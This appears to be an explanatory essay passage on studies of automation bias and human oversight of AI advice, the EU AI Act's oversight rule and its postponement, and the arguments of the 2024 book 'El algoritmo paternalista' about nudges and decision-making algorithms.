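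Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a scheme similar to the proposal. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, including one on predicting rearrest. In all ten, the scheme was more accurate than the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the person decides, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. It also required more work, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person.

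However, the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than the usual arrangement when the AI was wrong, which is the situation Agudo and colleagues studied. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own answer rejected it 80% of the time. But the second person sided against a wrong AI only 47% of the time, often because people and the AI made the same mistakes. The scheme was still more accurate overall because it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. If those gains and losses held elsewhere, the scheme would be more accurate overall wherever the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases.

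Berger and colleagues had the second person judge the case from scratch. Agudo and colleagues have in mind an auditor who would examine the disagreement itself. That auditor might catch more of the AI's mistakes, or might be drawn towards its answer, as other people can be.

### Warnings and the EU's rule on oversight

Warning people that the AI makes mistakes would be simpler. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026). Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells predominated. An AI gave a recommendation for each image and was always wrong about one type of image, which made up 10 of the 60.

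In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those ten images. People who read that 80% were correct misclassified 20%, and those told nothing misclassified 29%. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but the difference between those two wordings was not significant. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced people's errors from about 30% to 17%.

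The third experiment repeated the general warning and added a group that worked without the AI. This time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was advising. The error rate was 32% with the warning, 35% without it, and 4% among people who had no AI. After the AI was switched off, the rates were 15%, 24% and 6% respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people overcome the AI's bias, because the warned group no longer differed significantly from the unassisted one. This is fairly weak evidence, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either.

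These results bear directly on the European Union's AI Act, which relies on much the same remedy. The Act's rule on human oversight, *Article 14* (available online from the European Commission), mentions automation bias by name. Providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, to understand the system's limitations, and to disregard or reverse the output. The article does not require anyone to judge before seeing the output. It requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and some uses in policing and border control may be exempt.

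The third experiment suggests that people can know an AI makes mistakes and still follow it when it is wrong. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The order of the steps is part of that design. Enforcement may also be difficult because, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective.

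The oversight rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July postponed it. The European Commission timeline now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, adds that providers can keep selling a model of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design stays the same.

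## The paternalist algorithm: the argument of the 2024 book

In *El algoritmo paternalista. Cuando mande la inteligencia artificial* ("The paternalist algorithm: when artificial intelligence is in charge"), Agudo and Liberal ask why people agreed to hand decisions to machines. Rules like the AI Act's deal with decisions that organisations have already handed over. Katakrak, a Pamplona publisher, released the book in November 2024 under a Creative Commons licence, so anyone can download it free. According to a footnote in the book, Bikolabs ran from late 2017 to 2023 and Agudo joined in 2018. The laboratory had apparently closed, and Agudo's post there had presumably ended, before the book came out.

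Agudo Díaz and Liberal find it puzzling that Western societies prize the freedom to decide and yet let algorithms screen job applicants and allot public aid. They trace this to the beliefs that machines decide well and people decide badly. Libertarian paternalism then made it respectable to steer people for their own good, and software made it possible to steer millions at once. Convenience is a simpler explanation for much of this. Many drivers, for example, use a route planner because it saves time, regardless of how well they think people make decisions.

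### The old hope for machines

People hoped to hand work to machines long before computers existed. In 1833 John Adolphus Etzler promised a paradise without labour, powered by wind and water. He founded a society to build it in the tropics, which split in 1846. Agudo Díaz and Liberal argue that the hope survived such failures, but that the work people want machines to do has changed. People once wanted them to do the dirty, dull and dangerous jobs, whereas companies and governments now also give them decisions that require judgement.

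The authors accept one argument for the superiority of algorithms, that computers process far more information than people, but they add that this information is a simplified picture of the world. A dating site, for example, compares profiles that people wrote to look attractive. The authors reject two other arguments, that algorithms are unbiased and that algorithms are neutral.

They have some evidence of their own on bias. In 2020 Bikolabs tested Amazon's image-recognition software on pairs of pictures showing a man and a woman with the same object. The software recognised a drill only when the man held it, labelled the woman's hammer a hairdryer, and used the label "cleaning" only for women. The book does not give the number of pairs, so the test shows that such errors occur but not how often.

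The 2022 review with Martínez and Matute, *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, supports the same point from psychology. It concentrates on more general habits of thought than racism and sexism, which it treats as already well known. For example, people tend to click the first search results because of the primacy effect, so a search engine that learns from clicks may treat those results as the most relevant and put them first again.

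None of this answers the best case for algorithms, which is that good ones make fewer errors than human judges. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, whom Agudo Díaz and Liberal quote, claim only this and concede that algorithms are imperfect, so examples of bad algorithms cannot refute them. Agudo Díaz and Liberal criticise COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, for being right only about 65% of the time, but they do not say how often judges are right. Their stronger complaint is that a private company keeps its workings secret, which makes its assessments hard to scrutinise however accurate they are.

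### The "word-of-machine effect"

Agudo Díaz and Liberal use this term for the point at which an automated recommendation takes priority over human judgement. In their example, police arrested Robert Williams, an American, for theft from a luxury watch shop after a facial-recognition system picked him out. When Williams said he looked nothing like the thief in the security footage, he was told that the computer said it was him.

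The term originally had a narrower meaning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts*, Longoni and Cian (2022) found that people prefer an AI's recommendation when practical qualities matter most and resist it when pleasure matters most. Even for practical goals, the preference reversed when the advice had to match someone's unique tastes. They ran ten experiments with more than 3,000 people, according to Newswire's *Darden School of Business and Boston University Release Research on Word-of-Machine Effect*.

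This is awkward for the book, because many of its everyday examples, such as Netflix and Tinder, involve pleasure and personal taste. Longoni and Cian's results suggest that people would be wary of a machine's advice on such matters. Agudo's doctoral experiments loosely fit that pattern, since the compatibility badge seemed less effective for dating than for voting. *Automation bias* describes the Williams case better, because the police had contrary evidence in front of them and still followed the machine.

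*When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations or Resist Them* (Longoni and Cian, 2020) reports that people accept AI recommendations when the AI assists a human instead of replacing one. The presence of an official might therefore make a system more acceptable without making it more accurate. This supports Agudo Díaz and Liberal's complaint that human supervisors can create a false sense of security.

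### Doubts about human judgement

Until the 1950s, economists commonly assumed that people weigh every option and choose the best. The economist and social scientist Herbert Simon proposed instead that people have limited attention, memory and time, and settle for an option that is good enough. Agudo Díaz and Liberal do not dispute this "bounded rationality", but they object to the conclusions others drew from it.

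From the 1970s, Kahneman and Amos Tversky collected cases in which mental shortcuts lead to systematic errors. In one case, participants read about Linda, a former student with a strong interest in social justice. Between 85% and 90% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, though the first can't be more likely than the second. Such results, and the bestsellers about them, spread the idea that people are incorrigibly irrational. The authors dispute this by citing Simon, who insisted that bounded rationality "is not irrationality", and Evans and Stanovich, two leading theorists of fast and slow thinking, who call it a fallacy to blame intuition for every error.

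The errors are real, even if people drew overly broad conclusions from them. Agudo's own research depends on them, since her doctoral experiments used covert recommendations that exploited a known bias. The review *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence* links such biases to financial bubbles and medical misdiagnosis. The book and the review are compatible if biases justify helping people decide but not deciding for them. The review itself refers to research on reducing biases, or debiasing.

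### Nudges and libertarian paternalism

If people make predictable errors, others can use those errors to guide them. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed doing this to steer people towards choices that leave them better off by their own judgement, while keeping every option open. They called the approach *libertarian paternalism*. Its tool is the *nudge*, a feature of how options are presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing financial incentives. For example, putting water at eye level is a nudge, but taxing sugary drinks is not.

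Defaults are among the most effective nudges. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people to imagine moving to a state with a particular policy on organ donation. About twice as many agreed to donate when donation was the default as when it was not. In Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree in advance to save more whenever their pay rises, and can opt out at any time.

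Thaler and Sunstein's main defence of nudging is that nobody can present options neutrally. Something has to come first on a menu, so whoever arranges it may as well try to help. Agudo Díaz and Liberal accept that neutrality is impossible but object that nudges exploit people's weaknesses instead of helping people overcome them, and that companies use the same methods for profit. The second objection concerns misuse, which Thaler and Sunstein could condemn too. The first is stronger, but it applies less to a scheme like Save More Tomorrow, which people join knowingly and can leave.

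Sunstein also co-wrote the defence of algorithms that the authors quote, and the two positions fit together. If an algorithm makes fewer errors than people, it could choose better defaults for them, and they could still refuse. Much then depends on whether they can refuse easily and know that an algorithm chose the default.

The book's most dramatic case is the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Agudo Díaz and Liberal write that its work for the Leave.EU campaign was "decisive" in the Brexit vote. They also say that an earlier campaign, which urged young Afro-Trinidadians not to vote, allowed the rival side to win Trinidad and Tobago's 2010 election. They describe the targeting but give no evidence that it changed enough votes to matter. Agudo was more cautious in the thesis, and the book cites no new study to explain the change. The case is also not a good example of libertarian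 paternalism, because the aim was to benefit the client, not the voters.

The size of nudge effects is also disputed. Facebook once altered the emotional tone of users' feeds to see whether their own posts would change to match. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer points out that the share of positive or negative words in users' posts changed by only about 0.1%. Some laboratory effects are far larger. When Banker and Khetani added a clearly inferior decoy to a range of products, people chose the similar but better product 48% of the time, and 77% of the time when an algorithm also recommended it.

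Agudo Díaz and Liberal report the dispute over whether nudges work and then dismiss it. They argue that the answer no longer matters once society has accepted that people's decisions can be redirected. That is partly right, because a government that believes in nudges may neglect laws or public information even if the nudges do little. But the authors also claim that people are losing their autonomy, and that claim depends heavily on the size of the effects.

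### What makes an algorithm paternalist

Agudo Díaz and Liberal define the *paternalist algorithm* as "intelligent" technology that anticipates people's decisions, automates them and so reduces their autonomy. They say the freedom of choice that libertarian paternalists promise is fictitious with a paternalist algorithm, because the software has usually narrowed the choice before anyone notices. Their fourth chapter moves from mild cases to total automation.

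| What the software does | Example from the book | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filters the options | Netflix's home page shows a small part of a catalogue of over 5,000 titles | Choose from what appears |
| Acts by default | Google Maps changes the route during a journey | Press a button to stop it, while driving |
| Assesses a case | RisCanvi rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending | Confirm or change the rating |
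| Decides, with a person on call | Airport gates match faces to passports | Step in when the system fails or flags a problem |
| Decides alone | Facebook's system selects who sees an advertisement | Nothing at the moment of decision |

The definition suggests a distinction between paternalist algorithms and ordinary recommenders. A bookshop's website that suggests a novel but keeps the whole catalogue easy to search leaves the choice to the customer, whereas an algorithm that hides half the catalogue, or orders the novel unless the customer objects, makes part of the choice itself. The authors do not keep to this distinction. They also count ordinary product suggestions as paternalist, and if every suggestion qualifies, the term no longer identifies a particular danger.

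"Paternalist" is also an odd word for some of the examples. A paternalist acts for someone's own good, whereas Facebook's advertising system serves Facebook and its advertisers. Other systems make decisions about people rather than on their behalf, such as BOSCO, the Spanish government's software for awarding an electricity subsidy, which rejected eligible widows and large families, according to the campaign group Civio. Wrongly rejecting them is a serious failure, but mainly one of public administration.

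Netflix cannot put 5,000 titles on one screen, and the authors have already conceded that no arrangement is neutral. Their objection to filtering must therefore be about who controls the filter and whether users can see it working. Bikolabs built a device with a similar aim, called Sebastian, which cut the power to a Google Home speaker on a spoken command so that members of the household could decide when it was able to listen.

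Only one of the table's five rows, the one about systems that assess a case for an official, is based on Agudo's experiments. Agudo Díaz and Liberal use the experiments on judging defendants to argue that human supervision does not reliably prevent an AI's errors. The results support this claim, but the book omits the first experiment's finding that people judged better after seeing a correct assessment. It also does not use the voting and dating experiments, although they are Agudo's most direct evidence on recommendations.

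For the other rows, the authors rely on journalism, audits and other people's research. One of their best sources is a 1983 paper on the "ironies" of automation, in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they distrust the human operator, then expect the same operator to take over in an emergency after hours of passive watching. None of Agudo's experiments has tested whether filters and defaults weaken people's autonomy over the years.

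### Capitalism and the authors' politics

The last chapter takes a political position that experiments could not settle. Agudo Díaz and Liberal borrow the term "capitalist realism", which the cultural theorist Mark Fisher used for the widespread feeling that no alternative to capitalism is possible. They argue that paternalist algorithms strengthen this feeling by showing people more of what they already like and sparing them the effort of choosing. They also attack "technological solutionism", Evgeny Morozov's name for the habit of treating political problems as technical ones. In their view, constant innovation speeds up the flow of capital without raising income from work.

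One step in the chapter's argument is particularly weak. The authors claim that technology designers cannot have a code of professional duties because they cannot foresee the results of their work. But they also explain that the codes of doctors and lawyers set out what is right regardless of the result, which makes uncertainty about results a reason to have a code.

Their practical demands are more moderate than their theory. They reject an all-or-nothing choice about AI and welcome it for dirty, dull and dangerous work. They want a public debate before authorities automate decisions about defendants or the protection of women from violent partners. They insist that humans should "always" make the final decisions. This has to be a moral claim, because they warn that a human supervisor may rubber-stamp the machine's answer.

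Agudo Díaz and Liberal offer no programme because, they argue, a ready-made solution would belong to the same fantasy as automation. Katakrak's note at the front of the book does call for free software and public digital infrastructure. No independent review of the book has turned up, so the available commentary is limited to that note and Cenzano's prologue.
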